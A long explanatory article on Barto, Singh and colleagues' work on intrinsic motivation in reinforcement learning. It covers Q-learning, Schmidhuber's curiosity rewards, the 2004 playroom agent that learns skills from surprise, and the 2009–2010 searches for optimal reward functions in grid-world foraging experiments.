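# Barto and Singh on intrinsic motivation and the origin of rewards in reinforcement learning

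## Reward in reinforcement learning and intrinsic motivation in psychology before 2004

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right answer. It acts, receives a number called a reward that scores how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when someone does a thing because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, as a child at play does, and extrinsic when the aim is something else, such as food, money or a high grade. Between 2004 and 2013, Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, Satinder Singh of the University of Michigan and their colleagues tried to bring the two subjects together. They asked how a learning program could be curious, and why evolution would produce animals that find anything rewarding other than survival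 and reproduction.

Both questions turn on what a reward is, and engineers and psychologists had used the word differently.

### The learning loop

Researchers call the learner the "agent" and everything it interacts with the "environment". At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (such as the position on a backgammon board), chooses an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward signal. The critic, which is part of the environment, computes this number from the state using a rule called the reward function. A designer who wants a program to win at backgammon might set the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, a review chapter published in 2013, Barto (2012) explains that this component is called a critic because a teacher would tell the agent what it should have done, whereas a critic only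 scores what it did.

The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and the agent learns by improving that policy. It cannot judge a policy by the next reward signal alone, since a good move may pay off only much later. The usual measure is the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward signal on the first step, $r_2$ the signal on the second, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, and a rat in a corridor reaches food worth 1 on its third step, with no reward before that. The food is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 at the entrance, 0.9 after one step, and 1 after two.

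Those three numbers make up a small value function, the agent's prediction of how much reward will follow from each state. The agent has to learn these predictions. A value function is useful because in many problems the reward is zero nearly all the time. An early move in backgammon may set up an advance that wins the game an hour later. An agent with a good value function can credit that move at once, because the move raises the predicted future reward.

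Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is one simple way to learn such predictions. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

In this rule, $r$ is the reward signal just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the best action in that state. The term in brackets is the error, the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what the agent had expected. The learning rate $\alpha$ (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects in each update.

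In the corridor example, if every estimate starts at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5, only the last step's estimate changes on the first trip. It rises to 0.5 because that step is rewarded. On the second trip, the middle step leads to a step with a positive estimate, so its own estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. The first step's estimate starts to rise on the third trip. Over further trips, the estimates for the first, middle and last steps settle near 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

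The estimates generally settle on the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The usual way to ensure this is to have the agent act at random a small fraction of the time. These random actions are a form of exploration, but they don't favor states that are new to the agent over states it already knows well.

### Why the agent is not the whole animal

The Q-learning rule is the same wherever the reward $r$ comes from. The theory takes the reward function as given, and Barto counts this as a strength because it let researchers develop the mathematics without committing to an account of how animals or machines produce their reward signals. It also misled many people, who saw reward drawn in the standard diagram as an arrow from the environment to the agent and concluded that reinforcement learning could deal only with extrinsic motivation.

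In Barto's view, the agent corresponds only to the component of an animal or robot that learns from reward, so it is a mistake to read "agent" as "animal" and "environment" as "the world outside the skin". Muscles, blood sugar, hormones and stored memories all lie outside that component, so they belong to its environment even though they are inside the body. Barto and Singh call these parts the internal environment, and they put the source of reward there as well. Singh, Barto and Chentanez wrote in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that "the critic is in an animal's head." A pat on the head is an event in the outside world, but it becomes a reward signal only when something in the nervous system turns it into one. Barto takes the distinction between rewards and reward signals from the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz. Schultz describes rewards as objects or events that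 bring an animal back for more, and reward signals as what reward neurons in the brain produce.

The critic belongs outside the agent, even when both are in the same brain, because the agent must not have complete control over its reward signals. If it could set them high at will, it would have nothing to learn.

Once the critic is inside the organism, every reward signal is internal, including those for food and curiosity. Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards therefore can't be distinguished by whether the signal is internal or external. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper with the same main title as the 2004 one, show that both kinds of reward can involve the environment and the animal's internal state. Monkeys enjoy working a mechanical puzzle, so an intrinsic reward can have an external source. An extrinsic reward such as food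 also depends on an internal state, because its appeal varies with how full the animal is.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the redrawn diagram does not change the mathematics. It removes an objection but does not define intrinsic motivation. Barto thinks the internal environment plays a different role in curiosity, because whether an event is novel or surprising depends on what the organism already remembers and believes. This difference still does not clearly separate intrinsic from extrinsic motivation.

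### From drives to curiosity

Psychologists had been arguing about a similar boundary since the middle of the century. The dominant account was the drive theory that Clark Hull set out in the 1940s and early 1950s. In this theory, a bodily deficit creates a drive, such as hunger or thirst, and the drive energizes behaviour. Whatever reduces the drive is rewarding, and the animal learns to do it again. This is primary reward, which an animal has from birth. Other things can become rewarding by predicting primary reward, as a sound might if it always came just before food. This learned kind is secondary reward. Hull held that all behaviour traces back to the basic drives through either primary or secondary reward.

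Neither drive theory nor behaviourism could account for play and exploration, which seemed to happen spontaneously, without outside reinforcement, according to *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), an essay on the work of the psychologist Edward Deci. Daniel Berlyne, who did much to draw psychologists' attention to such behaviour, recalled in *Curiosity and Exploration* (*Science*, 1966) that the literature had ignored it until about fifteen years earlier, apart from a few isolated studies.

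Several experiments then produced results that were hard to explain. Under some conditions, hungry rats explored an unfamiliar space before eating, and rats crossed an electrified grid to reach somewhere new. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles, and get good at them, with no food or drink as a reward. The term "intrinsic motivation" seems to have first appeared in Harlow's paper.

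The simplest repair was to add new drives to Hull's list. Harlow and two co-workers proposed a manipulation drive, and others proposed drives for exploration and activity. In a 1959 paper, Robert White objected that these were drives in name only. A monkey without a puzzle has no deficit in any bodily tissue. A meal ends hunger, but no similar event ends exploration, which gradually declines. An exploring animal also seeks novelty, which should increase an exploration drive, so an increase in the drive, rather than a reduction, would have to be the reward. And if satisfying the drive ends in boredom, boredom would have to be the animal's goal.

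White instead proposed that these urges all serve competence, meaning the ability to deal effectively with one's surroundings. An animal with nothing urgent to do spends the time finding out what it can make happen. Barto says this idea greatly influenced the group's thinking: a broad set of skills, learned for no particular purpose, makes later problems easier to solve.

White said little about exactly what makes a situation interesting. Berlyne suggested novelty, surprise and complexity, in moderate amounts because too little is dull and too much is unpleasant. A 1957 experiment by William Dember, Robert Earl and Noel Paradise fits this well. They put rats, one at a time, in a figure-eight runway. One loop had horizontal stripes on its walls, which look much the same to a running rat, and the other had vertical stripes, which flicker past. Rats that first preferred the horizontal loop later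 spent most of their time in the vertical one, while those that first preferred the vertical loop rarely switched. When the researchers then used horizontal stripes in one loop and plain walls in the other, the rats moved towards the stripes, so they were attracted by complexity rather than by anything special about vertical lines. Dember and Earl proposed that a pattern becomes simpler to an animal as the animal gets used to it, so the most attractive level of complexity keeps rising.

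Surprise can serve as an error signal for learning or as a motive, and the two roles are easy to confuse. Many learning rules treat surprise as an error to correct. In Q-learning, for example, the bracketed term in the update measures how wrong the agent was. An agent can learn from such errors without tending to seek them out. Berlyne claimed that animals are motivated to seek out surprise.

### Is curiosity learned from food?

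Hull's theory still had one good defence, which was that exploring might be a secondary reward. Animals that explore find food, so exploring could become attractive through its association with food, as the sound of a tin-opener does for a pet.

Barto and Singh cite two arguments against this. The first is that children explore very soon after birth, before they could have experienced the many pairings of exploration with feeding or comfort that the theory requires. Berlyne also made this point, according to *Knowledge and surprise*, an Oxford lecture handout on curiosity. The argument is not quite decisive by itself, because a follower of Hull could reply that newborns feed many times a day and look around while they do it.

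The second argument is harder to rebut. A secondary reward stops motivating an animal unless the thing it predicts keeps following it. For example, an animal soon stops working for a sound that no longer comes before food. In experiments, however, the chance to explore kept motivating animals even when it was not paired with food again. If its appeal had come from an association with food, that appeal should have faded.

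All sides agreed that cautious exploration helps an animal to forage, escape and find mates. They disagreed about whether the animal learns the motivation to explore from its own experience of what exploring leads to, or whether evolution built it in. Singh and colleagues judged in 2010 that most of the evidence favours evolution. Barto allows that learned secondary reward may explain some of the behaviour people call intrinsically motivated, but holds that such behaviour need not depend on it.

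In reinforcement learning, primary reward corresponds to the reward function, which the agent has from the start, and secondary reward corresponds to the value function, which it learns. If curiosity is primary, a designer should write it into the reward function alongside any rewards for food or winning. The agent then learns a value function that predicts both kinds of reward, so things that predict something interesting can become attractive, just as things that predict food do.

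### The first curious learning agents

Jürgen Schmidhuber, then a computer scientist in Munich, had already built agents along these lines. They contained a world model, a module that learns to predict what the agent will sense next. In the first version, which Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990, the agent received an intrinsic reward in proportion to the model's prediction error, so it sought out situations that the model predicted badly. As the model improved in those situations, the errors and the reward shrank, and the agent moved on, which Schmidhuber called boredom.

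In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out a flaw in this design. Some things remain unpredictable no matter how long the agent studies them. A screen of random static would always produce prediction errors, so the agent would keep receiving reward for watching it without learning anything.

The remedy was to pay for improvement. Schmidhuber added a second module that learns how large an error to expect from the world model in each situation. When a new observation leads this module to lower its estimate, the agent receives the difference as reward. Static now pays nothing on average, because the expected error there is large but stays large. Neither does anything the agent has already mastered. The reward is in the places where the model is still getting better. The signal that goes into the Q-learning rule is then a plain sum:

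$$r = r_{\text{ext}} + (e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}})$$

The first term is whatever extrinsic reward the task provides, if any, and the bracket is the fall in expected error.

Schmidhuber reports a test in an artificial world of 100 states, whose responses to the agent were partly random and partly regular. The world model's error on the regular part fell up to ten times faster than it did for an agent that explored at random. This is a large gain, but random exploration is a weak baseline, and the test measured only the quality of the world model, not whether the agent would also earn more extrinsic reward.

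Richard Sutton, Barto's former student and co-author of the field's standard textbook, used a simpler method. In his programs, the agent became more likely to try an action again the longer it had gone without trying it. Barto counts this "exploration bonus" of 1991 as a form of intrinsic reward. Schmidhuber objected that exploring based on elapsed time wastes effort on parts of the world that the agent already models well. That is true in a world that never changes, but in a changing one the agent may need to recheck what it has learned, and the bonus leads it to do so.

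These designs differ in what earns a bonus, but in all of them the agent adds the bonus to the reward signal and learns as usual. Schmidhuber wrote in another 1991 paper that "there is no need for devising a separate system," and Barto takes this remark as the idea behind every attempt to produce curiosity with reinforcement learning. This approach makes the learning easy, since any method that can learn to find food can learn to find novelty, but deciding what the critic should reward is still hard.

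## The 2004 playroom agent, which learns skills from surprise

The curious agents of 1990 and 1991 explored to know their world better, but the agent that Barto, Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez built in 2004 explored to be able to do more. They wanted it to gain what White had called competence, by learning reusable skills before anyone gave it a task. Barto has since explained his disagreement with Schmidhuber by saying that prediction is useful only because it helps an animal control things, as a weather forecast helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella.

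Two 2004 papers describe the agent. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Barto and Chentanez, sets out the algorithm. The proceedings site lists its authors in reverse order. *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, a companion conference paper by Barto, Singh and Chentanez, gives more of the psychology.

### Options and option models

The researchers took their precise definition of a skill from work that Sutton, Doina Precup and Singh had published in 1999. This kind of skill, called an option, has three parts: a policy for acting, a set of states in which the skill can start (the initiation set), and a condition for stopping. *Intrinsically Motivated RL*, a set of lecture slides from Barto's university, includes the example of a robot docking with its charger. The robot can start the skill wherever the charger is in sight, and it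 stops when it has docked or lost sight of the charger. The policy responds to each new state rather than following a fixed sequence of moves, so a robot nudged off course can steer back.

An option model is the agent's prediction of what will happen if it uses the skill. For each starting state, it gives the reward the agent can expect along the way and the states in which the skill is likely to end. Barto and Şimşek (2005), in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, write the second part as

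$$P^o(x \mid s) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, p(x,k)$$

Here $p(x,k)$ is the probability that option $o$, started in state $s$, ends in state $x$ after exactly $k$ steps, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The score rises as the skill becomes more reliable or quicker. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a skill that always reaches $x$ in three steps scores 0.9³, or about 0.73, and one that always takes one step scores 0.9.

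Until then, designers mostly wrote the options themselves. A few programs created their own options, but generally while working on a particular problem. The 2004 agent creates options without being given a problem to solve.

### From surprise to boredom

The designers had to specify which events were interesting, or "salient". In their experiment, any change in light or sound counted. Suppose the agent, acting at random, flicks a switch and the light comes on for the first time. It creates an option for turning the light on, which ends in any state where the light has come on. At first, the option's initiation set, the states from which it can start, contains only the state just before the event. Whenever the agent later moves from a new state into one already in the set, it adds the new state, so the places where it can start the option gradually spread from the switch to the rest of the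 room.

The critic then pays an intrinsic reward for the surprise:

$$r^{i} = \tau\,[\,1 - P^{o}(s' \mid s)\,]$$

In this formula, $s$ is the state before the event, $s'$ is the state just after it, and $P^{o}$ comes from the model of the option for that event. The constant $\tau$ (tau) sets the size of the reward for surprise relative to other rewards. With $\tau$ at 1, the first occurrence gives a reward of 1, because the new model's prediction starts at 0. The reward falls to 0.5 when the prediction reaches 0.5, and to 0.1 when it reaches 0.9. Events that are not salient give no surprise reward, however unexpected.

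The agent adds this intrinsic reward to any extrinsic reward and uses the sum as $r$ in the Q-learning rule. After a few surprises, the actions that turn on the light have high estimated values, so the agent keeps returning to the switch. With this practice, the skill improves, the model predicts the event better, and the intrinsic reward shrinks until the agent gets "bored", as Singh and colleagues put it, and moves on. If the light then comes on in a state that is new to the agent, the prediction is low, so the intrinsic reward is high again.

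Intrinsic reward trains only the agent's choice of what to do, not the skills themselves. Each option has its own value function, which the agent updates with extrinsic reward and a fixed reward for reaching the option's event. The reward for surprise is meant to disappear, so an agent that learned a skill from it would have less and less reason to perform the skill well. With separate value functions, the agent can still turn on the light efficiently long after the light has stopped being surprising.

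The agent also updates all its options at once. If it moves its hand towards the switch while looking for the bell, it uses that step to update the light-on option too, provided that the same action was possible under that option. Each option becomes an action the agent can choose, so the skill for a difficult event can use the skill for an easier one. The agent can use an option's model to estimate the skill's value in a given state without trying it there.

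Singh and colleagues took the idea of rewarding surprise from neuroscience. Dopamine neurons respond to a new and striking stimulus much as they respond to an unexpected reward, and the response fades as the stimulus becomes familiar.

### The monkey in the dark

The researchers tested the agent in a simulated playroom, a five-by-five grid with a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey, and two blocks that worked as buttons. The blue block turned music on and the red one turned it off. The agent had an eye, a hand, and a marker it could place on a square. It could use most objects only when its eye and hand were both on them. When it kicked the ball, the ball rolled in a straight line to the marker.

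The monkey cried out only if the bell rang while music was playing in a dark room. This was awkward to arrange, because the blocks all looked grey in the dark. The agent had to turn the light on to find the blue block and then turn it off again. Starting in the dark, it needed 14 steps:

- look at the switch, move the hand there and turn the light on (3 steps);
- look at the blue block, move the hand there and press it (3);
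- look at the switch again, move the hand there and turn the light off (3);
- look at the bell, put the marker on it, look at the ball, move the hand there and kick (5).

An agent that already has the skills needs only four decisions: light on, music on, light off, ring the bell.

The agent learned the easy skills first, without being told what order to follow. Early in the experiment, it turned the light on and off many times, and the reward for each action fell with repetition. It kept using the switch afterward because it needed light to find the music. Once it had the easier skills, it learned the harder ones fairly quickly, receiving only a few rewards for surprise. The researchers examined the policy for making the monkey cry out and confirmed that it was built from the simpler skills.

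They then added an extrinsic reward for the monkey's cry and compared an agent that received both intrinsic and extrinsic rewards with one that received only the extrinsic reward. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the agent with both took far fewer steps to get from one cry to the next. The task is hard with extrinsic reward alone because the agent gets no reward until it completes the whole sequence by chance.

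### Skills without surprise

The faster agent received reward for surprise and had options. The slower one had neither, only single actions such as moving its eye, so the comparison does not show which difference explains the faster learning.

Barto and Şimşek tested the missing agent a year later. It created options for salient events and learned them as before, but received no intrinsic reward. In the monkey task, having skills helped greatly. Adding a reward for surprise did not help further, and giving surprise a large weight slowed learning. The results were similar in a simpler version of the playroom where turning on the music was the only salient event. Over 50 repetitions, intrinsic reward helped only slightly, and performance fell as they raised $\tau$ from 1 to 5 to 10.

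They identified two faults. First, the agent continued to value some actions long after the reward for them had gone, which they jokingly compared to obsessive-compulsive disorder. Q-learning makes this likely because each update corrects only a fraction of the error, so a value built up by early surprises takes many visits to wear off. Second, the effect of the reward stayed close to the event that produced it, so it did little to draw the agent from across the room. This may be because, under the 2004 update rules, the value of using a skill includes the extrinsic reward along the way but not the reward for surprise at the end.

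Barto and Şimşek also tried paying for improvement in the option models:

$$r^{i}_t = \sum_{o}\;\sum_{s \in I_o}\;\sum_{x \in G_o}\big[\,P_t(x \mid s,o) - P_{t-1}(x \mid s,o)\,\big]$$

$I_o$ is the set of states where option $o$ can start, $G_o$ is the set of states that achieve its goal, and $P_t$ is the option model at step $t$. If practice raises one of the model's predictions from 0.5 to 0.6, the agent receives a reward of 0.1. This reward helped early in learning but later distracted the agent from the monkey.

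They argued that intrinsic reward should not be judged on a single task. They defined extrinsic reward as reward designed for one problem, and intrinsic reward as reward designed to help with a wide class of problems. An agent that spends time building a repertoire of skills should do worse on its current task but better on many later ones. The argument is reasonable, but neither they nor the 2004 papers tested the agent on a series of later tasks, so the benefit remained a prediction.

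The control also suggests that the choice of salient events mattered more than the reward. The monkey's cry depends on light, music and a bell, and the designers had defined changes in light and sound as salient. An agent that turns every such change into a skill is bound to learn the parts of this task. The same agent would have learned nothing from useful events that were silent and invisible.

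A more recent agent finds interesting events itself, without a list from its designer. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) describe an agent that estimates how novel each screen of a game is and creates an option when novelty rises sharply. The agent works out which parts of the image account for the rise and learns to bring back only those parts. It explored faster than agents without options in three tests where rewards are rare, including the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The designer still chooses the measure of novelty.

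### Events that stay random

The surprise formula also has the weakness that Schmidhuber had found in the first version of his curious agent. If the playroom had a lamp that came on in one of ten colours at random, and the agent could see the colour, the option model could never give any colour more than a 0.1 chance, because it predicts the exact state that will follow. The agent would get a reward of about 0.9 every time it turned on the lamp, forever, even with nothing left to learn. A switch that failed half the time would cause less of a problem, because the model predicts where the skill will eventually end, and the agent can keep pressing until the light comes on. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, that prediction would settle at about 0.98 and the reward at about 0.02.

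*Intrinsically Motivated RL* warns that the algorithm "will forever chase unpredictable events". The list of salient events gives some protection, because a flickering screen produces no reward unless flicker is on the list. Programs without such a list are more likely to get stuck on noise. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) still describe exploration around sources of noise as an open problem, and, like Schmidhuber in 1991, they propose rewarding improvement in prediction.

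### Towards robots

Stout, Konidaris and Barto (2005) thought the algorithm was promising for developmental robotics, which tries to build robots that learn increasingly complex behaviour on their own, somewhat as children do. They tested it on a simulated robot in two rooms joined by a door. The robot began in the dark and could see only a glowing panel, which turned on the light. The light revealed another panel that opened the door, and the second room had a charger that gave extrinsic reward. By about 2,500 steps the robot was reliably working the light, and at roughly 12,500 it discovered how to open the door and reach the charger. By the end, at 25,000 steps, it did all of this efficiently and had learned that closing the door was not worth the effort.

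Stout and colleagues acknowledged that this was far from a real robot. They had hardwired the salient events, which they compared to an animal smelling food or seeing a predator move. The simulation gave the robot its exact position. They also acknowledged the problem with unpredictable events, and judged the algorithm poorly suited to learning directly from a real robot's sensors, which produce many continuously varying readings. They proposed adding lower layers of learning, such as a map the robot builds for itself, so that the algorithm could work with a simpler representation of the world.

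Soni and Singh (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning of Hierarchical Skills on the Sony Aibo robot*, tested the algorithm on a robot dog in a play area four feet square. They programmed basic abilities such as walking towards a ball, and made three events salient: getting the ball, reaching a loudspeaker, and reaching it with the ball. The task was to take the ball to the loudspeaker and then to a person, who rewarded the robot with a pat on the back. Learning the skills did not noticeably slow the robot down on this task. When it started again with the skills already learned, it quickly learned the task and then did it fairly consistently. The skills worked outside a simulation, but the robot had learned them while being rewarded for the same task, so this was not the test on new tasks that Barto and Şimşek's argument called for.

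### Why build it in?

For Barto, Singh and Chentanez, intrinsic reward only had to identify promising activities without missing too many useful ones. Later tasks would show which skills were worth having. They thought it plausible, though speculative, that evolution had tuned animals' motivation to do this. They chose their own agent's reward by hand, modeling it on dopamine neurons. The fact that the brain responds to surprise does not explain why an animal is better off for it, and in Barto and Şimşek's experiments the agent was sometimes worse off. It also leaves open why an animal would be born with a reward for anything besides survival and reproduction if evolution selects only for those.

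## Rewards found by searching for fitness, 2009 to 2010

Singh and Barto took up this question in 2009 with Richard Lewis, a psychologist at the University of Michigan. They had a computer try thousands of reward functions on a learning agent to find which ones made it fittest, whereas earlier they had written a reward for curiosity by hand. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguished between the reward that an agent learns from and the standard for judging whether its life is a success.

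The fitness function scores an agent's life by turning everything it observed and did into one number, such as how many meals it ate. The agent never receives this number. It learns only from its reward signals, much as an animal learns from pleasure and pain rather than from the number of its descendants.

### The optimal reward function

To test a reward function, a researcher gives it to an agent, puts the agent in an environment drawn at random from those it might be born into, lets it live out its life, and scores the result. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average score over such lives. Singh and colleagues, who extended the work in 2010 with Jonathan Sorg, wrote this as

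$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E\rangle} \{F(h)\}$$

Here $A$ is the agent, including its learning method and all its limitations, and $R_A$ is the set of reward functions it could have. An environment $E$ occurs with probability $P(E)$, $h$ is the history of the agent's life there, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that life. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, and "arg max" gives the reward function with the highest average fitness.

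The set $R_A$ must include a fitness-based reward function, which rewards only events that count toward fitness, so by definition the optimal reward function can't do worse than the fitness-based one. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does better and what else it rewards.

The definition contains one search inside another. The outer search, which represents evolution, compares reward functions over many lives. The inner search is the agent's learning during one life. Singh and colleagues expected the reward function to reflect what is constant across environments and the value function to reflect what is particular to one. If boxes always contain food but are in different places in each environment, a good reward function can make boxes attractive, and the agent has to learn where they are. An economics seminar abstract, SFU's *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, makes a similar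 division between a long evolutionary history, which has established that food is good, and the individual, who has local information about where to find it.

David Ackley and Michael Littman had already combined simulated evolution with learning agents in 1991, but Singh and colleagues note that this work evolved secondary reward directly and lacked a theoretical framework.

Their own search used brute force. For each reward function, they simulated many lives, tried several learning rates and amounts of random exploration, and kept the best result, so that no reward function scored poorly merely because the agent was badly tuned. This takes a lot of computing. Researchers using the same definition later simulated 300 lives for each of 312,130 reward functions in each of two environments, or more than 90 million lives per environment (*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial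 Intelligence*, 2026).

### A penalty for thirst

In the first two experiments, an agent that learned by Q-learning moved around a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms connected by gaps in the walls. In the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, food was in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied from life to life. Eating ended the agent's hunger for one step and added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to its fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

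The reward functions assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them, in lives of 75,000 steps. This was the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore loses an extra 0.04 per step when it is also thirsty, although thirst does not appear in the fitness function. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty of this kind. Fitness depended heavily on the size of the penalty and peaked at 0.04. Under some reward functions, the agent was thirsty far less of the time but spent too little time eating.

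The way Q-learning works suggests why a penalty helps. With fitness-based reward, the agent gets no reward for drinking. Q-learning passes value back only one step at a time, so the agent needs many trips from the water to the food to learn the value of drinking. With the penalty, the reward signal rises by 0.04 as soon as the agent drinks.

The simplest fitness-based reward, which is positive for eating and zero for everything else, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspected that this was because it had no negative values. The agent's estimates start near zero, so a small penalty on every hungry step makes the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't, and it explores more. They therefore also included fitness-based rewards that penalized every step without a meal, but the best reward function outperformed those too.

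### Playing with empty boxes

Singh and colleagues described the reward for water as extrinsic. In their second experiment, Boxes, they looked for something closer to play. Two boxes stood in corners of the same grid. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it then. An open box had a one in ten chance of closing at each step. Each meal added 1 to fitness.

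The researchers tried about 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed. In one condition, a life lasted 10,000 steps, with food throughout. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, which represented an extreme version of a childhood in which the agent can only play.

In the condition with a childhood, the best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. After a meal, it gave 0.5 if both boxes were open and 0.3 if only one was.

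There is no food during the first 10,000 steps, so the agent is always hungry and loses 0.05 on nearly every step. Only opening a box reduces the loss, to 0.01 for one step. The agent therefore learns where the boxes are and how to get from one to the other, and it keeps opening them. When food appears, it has little left to learn except when to eat, and its fitness rises at a nearly constant rate from then on. An agent with the best fitness-based reward function loses 0.01 on each hungry step, whether or not a box has just opened. It has no reason to open boxes until they contain food, so its fitness rises slowly at first.

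Opening a box is a primary reward for this agent. The agent has never eaten, so it can't be opening boxes in order to eat, though an observer can see that the play prepares it for eating. The reward stays the same however often the agent opens the boxes, unlike the 2004 agent's reward for surprise.

Play did not depend on the childhood either. When food was available from the start, the best reward function gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 at a half-open box, depending on the state of the other box, and slightly less than zero otherwise.

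Singh and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen the closing rate by experiment so that visiting both boxes would be advantageous. An open box takes about ten steps to close, and the walk between the boxes takes fewer than ten on average, so an agent that runs back and forth can eat more than one that waits. The agent with fitness-based reward mostly loitered at one box, which might have been the better strategy if the boxes had closed faster. The reward for opening a box depends less on the closing rate, because the agent has to open a box to eat at any rate. A more serious limitation is that the reward functions could respond only to hunger and boxes, so anything rewarding besides eating had to involve the boxes.

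### Foraging for hidden worms

The 2010 paper added an experiment with a different kind of agent. A bird lived on a three-by-three grid made up of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could see a worm only when it was on the same square.

The bird did not use Q-learning. It kept count of what had followed each action in each state, treated these counts as a model of the world, and at every step chose the action that looked best according to the model. Its reward function had two parts:

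$$r(s,a) = \beta_F\,\phi_F(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

The first feature, $\phi_F$, is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise. In the second, $c(s,a)$ is the number of steps since the bird last took action $a$ in state $s$. An action it took one step ago earns nothing, and one it last took ten steps ago earns 0.9, before weighting. This is similar to Sutton's exploration bonus. The search chose only the two weights, $\beta_F$ and $\beta_c$. Singh and colleagues report these averages over 200 lives of 10,000 steps:

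| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on time since last tried | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |
| None (the bird acts at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

With the best weights, the bird gets a reward of about 0.89 for an action it hasn't taken for ten steps, about six times its reward for eating. The small reward for eating is still necessary, because without it the bird would eat a worm only as a side effect of exploring.

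The bird with fitness-based reward gets stuck because its model is wrong. At first the model predicts no food anywhere, so all actions look equally good and the bird wanders until it happens to eat a worm. The model then predicts that there may be food at that spot, so the bird keeps going back. The next worm is always somewhere else, and it stays there until the bird eats it. Each failed visit lowers the predicted chance of food at the old spot but never to zero, while the model predicts no food in the other corridors. The average of 1.1 worms fits this account, since most birds would eat only one worm.

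This makes 1.1 a very weak baseline. The bird acts at random only to break ties, and even a few random moves would eventually free it. The random bird is a better comparison, and the best reward function led to almost seven times as many worms as that bird got. The researchers had also picked the second feature because they expected systematic exploration to help. The experiment shows that a built-in reward for exploring can greatly improve the fitness of such an agent, but not that evolution would produce that feature if it started without it.

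### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

The bird needs a reward for exploring because it doesn't remember where it has already looked. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) compared the bird with an agent that remembers where it has looked and plans accordingly. Over 200,000 steps, the agent with the better memory ate a worm about every 9 steps, and the bird with the best reward function ate one about every 13. The reward made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

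They argued that this holds generally. An agent that could work out the best possible behaviour from fitness-based reward would gain nothing from any other reward. Real agents are bounded by short lives, poor memories or crude planning, and a different reward can partly correct for these limits. This also answers the question about evolution. An animal can't work out from reproductive success alone what it should do next, so it does better if other things are rewarding too.

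Their clearest test used the same corridors, but now the bird could always see the worm and was limited in how many steps ahead it could plan. It never needed more than eight. At a depth of zero, the bird acted at random whatever its reward function. At a depth of eight or more, fitness-based reward was the best possible. At depths in between, a bird with fitness-based reward moved at random when the worm was too far away for any of its plans to reach. Rewarding it for actions it hadn't taken recently made it search systematically instead. At some depths, this helped at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

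The best reward depends on the agent's limitations, and it can be the opposite of a reward for curiosity. In another test, the agent could not distinguish the two squares of a dark room in the middle of the grid. With fitness-based reward, it kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward function strongly penalized places where the model made errors, so the agent took a longer route around the room and ate more than six times as many worms as it did with fitness-based reward. Schmidhuber's first curious agent, which was rewarded for prediction errors, would have gone to the dark room. Sorg and colleagues still included a small bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried, because without it the agent might never have built a model.

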